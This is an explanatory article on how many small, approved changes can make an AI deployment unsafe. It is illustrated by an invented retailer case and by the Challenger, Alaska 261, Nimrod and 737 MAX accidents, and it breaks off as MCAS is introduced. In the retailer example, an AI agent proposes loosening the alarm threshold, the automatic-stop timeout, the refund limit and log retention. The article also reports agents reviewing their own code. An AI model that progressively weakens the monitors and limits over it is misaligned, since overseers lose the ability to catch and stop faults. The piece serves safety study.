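# How small, locally reasonable changes can make AI deployments unsafe

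## What gradual drift into an unsafe deployment means

Gradual drift into an unsafe deployment happens when a series of small changes makes an AI system dangerous, though each change looked sensible when someone approved it. Reviewing any one change would reveal little to object to, because the danger comes from the changes' combined effect. Accident investigators have seen this pattern in aircraft, spacecraft and power stations. It has become a practical concern for AI because AI systems now write many of the changes to the software around them.

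The idea comes from research on industrial accidents. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner argued that large disasters tend to follow long periods of overlooked warning signs. Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan and Sidney Dekker developed the argument over the following decades. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept departures from a standard because no disaster has followed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied her term to AI products in late 2025, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the companies that build AI models.

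A *deployment* is a model in use together with its prompts, tools, permissions, monitors and surrounding software. The same model can be harmless when it drafts replies for a clerk to send and risky when it can move money, so a deployment can become less safe without any change to the model. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing code, settings or its own stored notes.

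The *safety margin* is the distance between how a system is operating and the point at which it causes harm. An engineer can state a bridge's margin in tonnes, but a deployment's margin depends on how much damage a wrong action can do and how long people take to notice and stop it. The margin can therefore shrink when someone changes an alarm, as well as when someone changes what the model can do.

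A change must pass an *approval test* before it takes effect. The test may be a colleague's review, automatic checks, or both. A *locally reasonable change* is one that a competent reviewer would approve given only the information available about that change. The term excludes bad changes that slipped past a tired reviewer.

*Cumulative drift* is the total distance that many changes move a system from its original safe state. Measuring it requires a *fixed baseline*, a reference state that stays the same while the system changes. Ordinary software review uses a *moving baseline*, which is replaced by the newest approved version after each change. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, a programmer proposes a change as a *pull request*, which shows the reviewer how the proposed version differs from the current one. Once a maintainer merges the request into the project, the merged version becomes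 the starting point for the next comparison. This helps reviewers find mistakes in the latest change, but the comparison doesn't show them any earlier changes.

### A running example

In this invented example, a large retailer launches a customer-service deployment in January. A model answers customers in a chat window and can issue refunds of up to $50 by itself, about 1,000 an hour. A monitor reads the log of every conversation, flags refunds that seem to break the company's rules, and raises an alarm if it flags more than 1 percent of the refunds in any hour. If no employee acknowledges the alarm within 15 minutes, refunds stop automatically.

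Before the launch, the company works out a worst case in which a fault makes every refund wrong and nobody answers the alarm. In the 15 minutes before the automatic stop, the model would pay out 250 refunds of $50, or $12,500. The managers have decided that the company could bear a loss of $150,000 from a single fault, which is 12 times that amount.

A separate AI agent maintains the deployment. It reads error reports and complaints and proposes changes to the settings. Each proposal has to pass automatic checks and an engineer's review.

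In March, after a sale, the discounted prices no longer match the monitor's price list. The flagged share settles near 1 percent and the alarm goes off about ten times a day. Staff investigate a week of alarms and find no wrong refunds. The agent proposes raising the threshold to 3 percent. The engineer agrees, knowing that people soon stop answering an alarm that is always false.

One night in May, a failed network link sets off the alarm. The engineer on call takes 20 minutes to acknowledge it. By then refunds have stopped, and restarting them takes all morning. The agent proposes lengthening the timeout from 15 minutes to two hours, which would give a sleeping engineer a fair chance to respond.

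Customers who request refunds over $50 have to wait a day for a member of staff to review them. By June, the records show that staff approve nearly all of these requests up to $200, and the agent proposes letting the model issue those refunds.

By August, storing conversations has become one of the deployment's largest costs. The agent proposes keeping a random tenth of the logs. The monitor works with percentages, and a random sample gives the right percentage on average.

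| Month | Change | Most that wrong refunds can cost per hour without an alarm | Worst loss between alarm and automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Launch | $500 | $12,500 |
| March | Alert threshold from 1% to 3% | $1,500 | $12,500 |
| May | Timeout from 15 minutes to 2 hours | $1,500 | $100,000 |
| June | Refund limit from $50 to $200 | $6,000 | $400,000 |
| August | Logs kept from all to one in ten | about $6,000 | $400,000 |

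The worst case is now 32 times what it was in January and $250,000 more than the company can bear. In the January system, the longer timeout alone would have raised the worst case to $100,000, and the higher refund limit alone would have raised it to $50,000, both well below the $150,000 the company can bear. But the effects multiply. An engineer who evaluates the refund limit by looking at refund records has no particular reason to think about a timeout that a colleague approved a month earlier.

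After the August change, the company could trace only about one in ten of the wrong refunds caused by a fault. The change looks the most harmless of the four because it leaves the worst case the same. The smaller sample also makes the alarm erratic. With 100 refunds an hour in the sample, four flagged refunds set off the alarm, and at the usual rate of false flags this will happen by chance about every two days. These false alarms will give someone a sound reason to raise the threshold again.

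At the end of August, no refund has gone wrong and the company has lost nothing. But the deployment is unsafe, because a fault that would have been a nuisance in January could now do damage that the managers had ruled out. None of them agreed to a possible loss of $400,000 or was even asked to accept one.

Agents already propose changes to settings like these. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines GitHub pull requests that alter infrastructure as code, the files that set up servers, networks and permissions. The sample includes 10,779 requests from agents that disclosed their involvement and 27,842 from agents that did not. Maintainers merged 76.3 percent of the disclosed agents' requests, 87.4 percent of the undisclosed agents' and 78.9 percent of people's. The high rate for undisclosed agents seems to reflect which projects they work in. Within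 the same project, maintainers were 4 percentage points less likely to merge an undisclosed agent's request than a person's, and about 10 points less likely to merge a disclosed agent's. Maintainers are somewhat choosier with agents but still merge most of their requests.

### Neighbouring problems

In gradual drift, a deployment becomes unsafe through a series of small changes, with no identifiable moment when the harmful action happens. Much work on AI safety instead concerns single harmful actions, such as an agent deleting a live database or sending one customer's records to another, which give a filter or reviewer a specific event to catch. When drift causes harm, the trigger may be trivial, such as another mismatch in a price list, and investigators have to look for the cause in months of approved changes.

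Sabotage spread over many steps can leave a record like that of gradual drift, but someone intends the result, so it is a security problem with its own defences.

Engineers who run machine-learning systems also speak of *data drift*, in which the inputs change while the system stays the same. If the retailer began to sell medicines, customers would ask questions that nobody had tested the model on, and its answers might get worse even though no one had changed a setting. Engineers usually detect data drift by comparing the statistics of incoming data with those of the data they used to build or test the system. In the running example, the deployment changed, but customers could have been asking for the same things in August as in January, in which case this comparison would show no difference. Each problem can also contribute to the other. When the sale in March changed the monitor's inputs,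 the agent responded by changing the monitor.

### How much code agents write and how much of it people review

Real projects now change much faster than four times in eight months. More than 40 percent of the pull requests that GitHub recorded in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million requests that month, about six times as many as in March. As Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, the figure counts first drafts, not lines of code, and covers only agents that GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher. Agents' requests are also more likely to change several files at once (87 percent, against 79 percent of other requests), which gives reviewers more to check.

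Some large developers report higher shares for their own code. At Google, the AI-written share of new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and has since reached 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google says its developers review this code. Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's production code by June 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*.

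Drift depends more on the number of changes that use up safety margin than on their share of all changes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main code repository had about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, a twelvefold increase in four months. If the same small fraction of changes used up some safety margin as before, drift that took a year at the May rate would take about a month. The fraction may well have fallen, since agents can test their work more thoroughly than a hurried programmer would, but it would have to fall by more than nine tenths to cancel the increase.

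It is harder to establish whether people are reading less of this code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) write that developers are reviewing agents' changes less often, and cite a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68 percent used coding agents daily at work. Public records only partly support their claim about reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of the roughly 13,000 with any recorded review, 59 percent had reviews only from agents. Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' activity on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5 percent of merged agent requests in established projects between mid-July and mid-August 2026, though its sample was only 268 requests. Maintainers can also read a change without commenting,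 so a missing record does not prove that nobody read it.

Some evidence suggests that teams instead grew more careful as agents became familiar. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34 percent of the projects that received agents' requests in May 2025 merged all of them without review, but only 13 percent did by February 2026. The data end just before the sixfold growth that GitHub recorded between March and September.

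*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that a high volume of changes may reduce review. The study follows open-source projects for AI research and counts a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it. The share of changes reviewed fell below 30 percent for the accounts that submit the most changes, or to 40 percent in a fixed panel of active projects. Overall, changes with signs of AI use received less review than others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

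*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. About 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14 percent said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written changes. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in the results.

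The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has deliberately reduced how much of the code people review. Claude writes about 90 percent of the product's code, and by Wang's account other instances of Claude check every pull request for bugs and security flaws. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none, though some parts of the code always require a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. To guard against going too far, it tracks the rates of incidents and of reverts (changes that had to be undone). From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40 percent.

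That is good evidence that the team's individual changes did not get worse. It is weaker evidence about drift, because people revert a change when they notice that it broke something, and none of the four changes at the retailer broke anything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. A reviewer without one can still judge whether a change fits the current code, but no reviewer could tell from memory how far that code has moved from a state that somebody once judged safe.

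## How repeated success shifted the accepted limit in the Challenger and Alaska Airlines 261 accidents

Aerospace organisations record what they judge safe and why. Investigators used such records to trace how an accepted limit had shifted over many years before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000. Qualified people had approved the steps, partly because years had passed without an accident. Both accidents are now standard examples in the theory of gradual drift.

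### Challenger: how much damage to a seal was acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped the Shuttle take off. NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the burning gas, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The original limit on O-ring damage was zero because, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all.

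In a 1977 pressure test, before the first flight, the joint opened slightly under load, though Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. This movement loosened the fit of the O-rings, especially the second one, the backup. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems. After a switch to larger O-rings and thicker shims, a NASA committee accepted the motor in 1980.

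The first damage occurred on the second flight, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded an O-ring about 0.28 inches thick to a depth of 0.053 inches. The joint held, and nobody raised the damage at the review before the next flight.

By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had concluded from further tests that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the Shuttle if it failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had continued to regard the second O-ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases.

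The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged O-rings in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers had calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. Marshall concluded in its report that erosion might happen again but was no reason to delay a launch. The programme now accepted the loss of about a third of an O-ring's thickness, although the worst predicted damage was only about 5 percent below the tested limit.

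Part of the damage came from the leak test that technicians ran before each flight, in which they pumped air between the two O-rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty O-ring, so between 1983 and 1985 they raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes channelled hot gas onto the O-rings. In the joint at the booster's nozzle, problems rose from 12 percent of flights at the lowest pressure to 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Engineers at both organisations knew of the connection but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that every joint had passed a valid test.

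In January 1985 the Shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the first O-ring in several joints, and for the first time heat reached a second one. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made such leaks more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". NASA headquarters received an 18-page analysis as a one-page chart that left out temperature.

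A flight that April contradicted the calculation. When engineers took the nozzle joint apart in June, they found that the first O-ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The second was also eroded but had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, which barred further flights unless somebody fixed the problem or justified flying with it. His team concluded that the leak test at 100 pounds had missed an O-ring that could never have sealed, and that testing at 200 pounds would catch any other like it. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. He answered that technicians were already testing those at 200 pounds.

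In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described these decisions as a repeating cycle. A flight produced a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew again. Each time, engineers compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, so the baseline moved. Another member of the Commission told Mulloy that as damage grew, "your criteria for, say, flight went up too". Mulloy agreed that this had happened when the O-ring failed to seal.

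The Commission blamed managers who had played down a known fault, but Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, under which waivers were an ordinary procedure. The record partly supports both views. Officials repeatedly reviewed the risk and signed off on it, as Vaughan's account would predict, but the two most senior levels of Shuttle management apparently never learned that a launch constraint existed. If Vaughan is otherwise right, stricter enforcement of the rules would have changed little.

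### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for Challenger's launch the next morning. In the conference call that followed, which the Presidential Commission reconstructed from participants' testimony, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. They feared that the rubber O-rings, stiffened by cold, would move too slowly to stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. In Thiokol's tests, an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

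Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he had no data to quantify the risk. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation to delay but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer for half an hour. One of them asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they recommended launching.

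Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the joint would fail, because it had never failed completely.

The engineers also based their limit on experience, choosing 53°F because it was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which had leaked a lot of soot. The original requirement was that gas should never reach the O-rings, and enforcing it would have stopped Shuttle flights in 1981.

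Challenger launched with its O-rings at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster failed, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because each successful flight was treated as a reason to expect the next to be safe. Twenty-four successful flights were weak evidence of that. If every launch had carried a one-in-20 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29 percent chance of 24 successes in a row. Also, none of those flights had launched at a temperature near 31°F.

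### Alaska Airlines 261: how long a screw could go without grease

Alaska Airlines Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, dived into the Pacific off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that keeps an aircraft's nose level. A motor tilts the stabilizer by turning a long screw, the *jackscrew*, inside a bronze nut. If the nut's threads fail, nothing else holds the stabilizer in place. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), about 90 percent of the threads had worn away before the rest sheared off.

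Mechanics routinely protected the nut by greasing the screw to slow the wear and, less often, measuring the slack between screw and nut to see how much the nut had worn. They did both at scheduled maintenance checks, which ranged from frequent, light A checks to rare, heavy C checks. The table gives each change to an interval in flight hours. Where the airline set an interval in months, the NTSB estimated the hours from how much the aircraft were flying at the time.

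| Date | Greasing interval | Wear-check interval | What changed, and the recorded justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours | First approved programme |
| March 1987 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours | Greasing moved from every second B check to every B check, as B checks went from 350 to 500 hours |
| July 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) | B checks abolished, greasing moved to every eighth A check, C checks set at 13 months; no justification found |
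| February 1991 | 1,200 hours | 26 months | A checks went from 125 to 150 hours; no justification found |
| December 1994 | 1,600 hours | 26 months | A checks went from 150 to 200 hours; no justification found |
| April 1996 | 1,600 hours | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) | C checks went from 13 to 15 months, on the maintenance records of five aircraft |
| July 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months | Greasing got its own schedule; the airline cited the manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |
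| April 2000 | 650 hours | 2,000 hours | Orders from the regulator after the crash |

Retellings often say that the greasing interval grew from about 300 hours to 2,550. The lower figure, 300 to 350 hours, comes from a 1964 specification by the manufacturer, Douglas, for the DC-9, from which the MD-83 descends. Douglas's first maintenance plans already allowed 600 to 900 hours. Alaska's own interval fell in 1987 and then grew about fivefold. (One passage of the NTSB report dates the last extension to April 1996 and puts it at 2,250 hours, but the report's detailed chronology gives July and 2,550.)

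Alaska Airlines' instructions called for greasing the jackscrew at every eighth A check. The airline lengthened the interval between A checks in 1991 and 1994, which increased the greasing interval by 20 and then 33 percent without any change to the instruction. The wear check was tied to every second C check. When the airline extended the C check interval in 1996, a manager testified, staff did not consider the tasks inside the check individually. The extension was 15 percent in calendar time, but the aircraft were also flying more hours a month, so the flight hours between wear checks grew by about half. The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 30 months or about 7,200 hours, whichever came first, but Alaska had adopted only the limit in months.

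The evidence for the final greasing interval was partly circular. Alaska cited the manufacturer's new figure of 3,600 hours, which made its own interval of 2,550 hours look cautious. The official who had chaired the committee that produced the manufacturer's figure testified that it was based on reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer. The committee had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change. Airlines' trouble-free records thus supported the manufacturer's longer interval, which Alaska then used to support its next extension. The NTSB objected that a lack of recorded problems is not enough to justify doing a critical task less often.

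The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted the extensions. The programme it authorised for Alaska in 1995 let the airline lengthen a periodic check by up to 10 percent of its current interval without asking the FAA. Eight successive extensions of that size would more than double an interval. Alaska's recorded extensions were larger than 10 percent, so this allowance does not explain them. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) quotes the NTSB's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, as saying that the FAA had "failed miserably".

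The last wear check on the accident aircraft took place in September 1997. Mechanics measured 0.040 inches of slack, the maximum allowed, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later, with the aircraft due to leave, another shift remeasured the slack at 0.033 inches and returned the aircraft to service. The next check was not due until March 2000. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours before it crashed. Normal wear over that time would have removed about another hundredth of an inch, but the nut wore about 12 times as fast because it had no effective grease. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, the agency's account of the accident, notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that should have carried grease to the threads. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour, but the manufacturer allowed four and a half hours.

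Both bad maintenance and drift played a part in the Alaska Airlines crash. The NTSB named insufficient greasing as the cause, and listed the two extended intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors. Greasing less often meant that one skipped or botched job did more damage, and checking for wear less often gave mechanics fewer chances to find that damage. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, mechanics would have checked the nut at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

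### Rasmussen's boundaries and Dekker's "drift into failure"

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a model of how organisations move towards accidents. The course text *Rasmussen and practical drift* explains that an operation works inside a space with three boundaries. If it crosses the economic boundary, it loses too much money and closes. If it crosses the workload boundary, it has more work than its staff and equipment can handle. If it crosses the safety boundary, it has accidents.

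Inside this space, people keep trying small variations in how they work. Managers favour cheaper variations and staff favour easier ones, so the operation moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary. Losses soon show up in the accounts, and people feel overwork within days. But accidents are rare, so hardly anyone has seen where the safety boundary lies, and it can shift when the technology or the organisation changes. The operation can keep moving towards it for years before anyone has a reason to stop.

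Rasmussen also noted that in systems with several layers of protection, weakening one layer usually has no visible effect because the others still hold. How much one group can safely change depends on what other groups have already changed. A planner at Alaska Airlines could have defended a longer interval between greasings as long as wear checks stayed frequent, but the airline extended both intervals in the same year.

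Both accidents show signs of the pressures in the model. In September 1997, a lead mechanic at Alaska wrote "PANIC" next to a note about ordering parts and doubted that the aircraft would leave on time. In December 1985, Thiokol staff asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he did so "Because I was asked to do it." One commissioner concluded that somebody did not want to be bothered with a review before every flight. Marshall staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's final review.

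The evidence about pressure on the launch decision itself is less clear. Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Commission staff that NASA's remarks on the call had little effect on his thinking. His answer is not conclusive, because people may not notice how pressure affects their judgment. This also makes the model's central cause hard to observe directly.

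A more general weakness of the model is that it can't predict which organisations will have a disaster. Almost every organisation tries to save money and effort, and most never have one. Rasmussen allowed for forces in the other direction, such as safety campaigns and regulators, but his diagram has no units, so a manager can't use it to work out how close the boundary is or which force will win.

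In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that a complex system can fail without a broken part or an incompetent person, because the same trade-offs that cause the failure make the system succeed on other days. Dekker also draws attention to the organisations meant to provide protection. At Alaska, the regulator accepted the extensions, and the manufacturer recommended a greasing interval even longer than the airline's. Dekker advises investigators to ask why each decision made sense to the people who made it, given what they knew.

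Alaska 261 is one of Dekker's main examples, but it doesn't fully fit the strongest form of the theory. Somebody failed to grease the screw properly, and the aircraft would probably have survived if the job had been done well. Drift explains why the airline had so little protection against an ordinary lapse, but not why the lapse happened.

### Objections from selection and hindsight

Researchers chose these accidents because they ended in disaster, so they are useful for studying how drift can cause an accident but not how often it does. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to study organisations that drifted just as far without an accident, and organisations that had accidents without drifting.

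The managers on the call before Challenger's launch made a similar mistake with temperature. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The managers missed this pattern because they left out the flights without damage, and a theory built only on accidents omits successes in the same way.

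The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) offers a rough comparison for Alaska 261 by surveying airlines that flew related aircraft. Airborne Express lubricated jackscrews every 500 flight hours, American Airlines every 900 and Hawaiian Airlines every 1,000. US Airways did so every 2,500 hours, close to Alaska's 2,550, and had no such crash. In Alaska's own fleet of 34 aircraft of this type, the NTSB knew of only three jackscrews that had worn unusually fast. It concluded that grease normally stayed effective for the full 2,550 hours. Almost every aircraft survived the long interval, as one would expect if it mattered mainly when someone lubricated the jackscrew badly.

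Hindsight can also make an accident seem more predictable than it was. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. But readers of the Commission's report see the O-ring memos one after another and already know the outcome, whereas NASA's managers saw them among hundreds of other concerns. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that the boosters had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Dekker has also objected that an investigator who looks for departures from procedure after an accident will find some, but there may be just as many on an ordinary day when nothing goes wrong.

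Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, objected to the word "failure". Written procedures never cover every situation, so people have to adjust them, and Hollnagel argued in 2009 that these adjustments normally add up to a "drift to success". In the running example, the retailer's engineer who approved a higher alarm threshold in March was trying to reduce false alarms, a real problem that would have persisted if the retailer had banned all such changes.

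In defense of the theory, *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out that broken procedures are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in what people regard as risky and what they prioritize. On this view, counting deviations on safe and unsafe days misses much of the drift. Vaughan's account of Challenger supports this, since NASA's procedures stayed largely in force while the meaning of "acceptable" changed.

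The written record also partly answers the hindsight objection, because it shows that some people saw the danger in advance. A Marshall memo from January 1978 warned that a badly sealed joint could leak hot gas and fail catastrophically. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that Thiokol risked losing a flight if it did not act. The evidence against the objection is weaker for Alaska. In 1991 the manufacturer sent airlines, including Alaska, a letter reminding them to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours. Alaska was then greasing it every 1,200 hours. In 1996 the manufacturer recommended every 3,600 hours, so a planner that year would have needed some reason to prefer the older advice.

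Defenders also cite the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights, contrary to the design, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance issue. On Columbia's last flight, foam damaged the heat shield and the Shuttle burned up on its return. The investigators suggested that NASA had drifted in the same way as before Challenger. A second accident at NASA makes coincidence less likely, but researchers still chose this case after the accident had happened.

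To test directly how often drift ends in disaster, researchers would have to choose organisations before anyone knew the outcome, measure how far each moved from a fixed baseline, and then count accidents. Disasters are so rare that the study would need many organisations and many years. Measuring how far a safety margin has shrunk is much easier. Anyone with Alaska Airlines' maintenance records could have worked out in 1996 that the greasing interval had grown fivefold in nine years.

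## How separately approved modifications combined in the Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two features of an aircraft can each seem acceptable for years, then become deadly when a further change combines them. Such a hazard may leave no trend in the records as clear as the one in Alaska Airlines' greasing interval. Investigators found such combinations in the loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod in 2006 and in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

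### Nimrod XV230: fuel next to a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a British patrol aircraft, derived from the Comet airliner, that entered service in 1969. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 had refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan when fire broke out in its lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that area had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

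The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's inquiry. Its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had met a hot air pipe in a *dry bay*, a compartment beside a fuel tank that should contain no loose fuel. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the hazard to design flaws that the manufacturers introduced on three occasions.

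| Date | Modification | Purpose | What it added to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Cross-feed duct | Carried hot compressed air between engines, so that crews could restart an engine in flight | A pipe at about 400°C in a bay that also held fuel pipes |
| About 1979 | Supplementary conditioning pack | Provided extra air conditioning, using air from the same duct | More hot pipe in the bay, and heat whenever the pack was running |
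| About 1989 | Permanent air-to-air refuelling | Let the aircraft fly longer missions | A way for overflowing fuel to reach the bay |

The fuel most probably caught fire on the pipework for the conditioning pack. So the 1969 duct supplied the heat, the 1979 pack brought it to that spot, and the 1989 modification probably supplied the fuel.

The RAF accepted all three modifications into service. It had first fitted the refuelling equipment in 1982 for the Falklands War, according to a Society of Petroleum Engineers column on the inquiry. After the accident, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", according to Army Technology.

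If Baber was right, the first modification was not a locally reasonable change, since an engineer in 1969 could have objected to the duct without knowing about later plans. The other two fit the definition better. The conditioning pack took its air from a duct that had been in service for ten years. An engineer assessing the refuelling equipment would have focused mainly on tanks and valves, and had less reason to consider hot components elsewhere in the aircraft.

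FlightGlobal reports that flight tests of a different version of the Nimrod in the mid-1980s revealed the risk of vented fuel reaching the hot pipe. The RAF confirmed that it took no corrective action on XV230's version. British Aerospace made the refuelling equipment permanent a few years after those tests.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so they had to infer where the fuel came from. *The Nimrod Review* considered an overflow during refuelling the most likely source and a leaking coupling inside the bay the second most likely. If a coupling leaked, the fire might have started even without the refuelling equipment, and the dangerous combination was complete at least ten years earlier.

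### Why the Nimrod's safety case missed the hazard

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and Baber's team at the ministry carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* called this work the best opportunity to find flaws that had lain dormant for years.

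BAE's engineers listed a fire hazard involving the hot duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, 40 percent of the hazards were still "Open" and 30 percent were "Unclassified". H73 was both. BAE's staff let the ministry and QinetiQ believe that the job was finished, and QinetiQ signed off the reports without reading them. The ministry's team then had to rate the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable".

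The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Feynman had objected to the same reasoning after Challenger, and it was even weaker here because the refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only part of that time.

Haddon-Cave (2017) reported in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the personnel or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The safety case also didn't address the lack of a fire-suppression system in the bay. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored deterioration.

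Such hazards were also easy to miss because engineers usually analyse an aircraft system by system, so one team studies the fuel system and another the air ducts. A *zonal hazard analysis* instead examines everything inside one compartment, whichever system it belongs to. A British government paper by the AAPWG, a working group on ageing military aircraft, notes that many aircraft entered service before this method was established, and that later modifications may have invalidated the analyses that did exist.

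This can't fully explain the Nimrod accident, because the engineers had recorded the right pair of systems as a hazard. They hadn't competently assessed how dangerous it was.

### Boeing 737 MAX: how MCAS gained power

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people aboard. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

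Boeing developed the MAX from the older 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, pilots who pulled back on the control column felt the resistance weaken, but US rules required a smooth response. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail.

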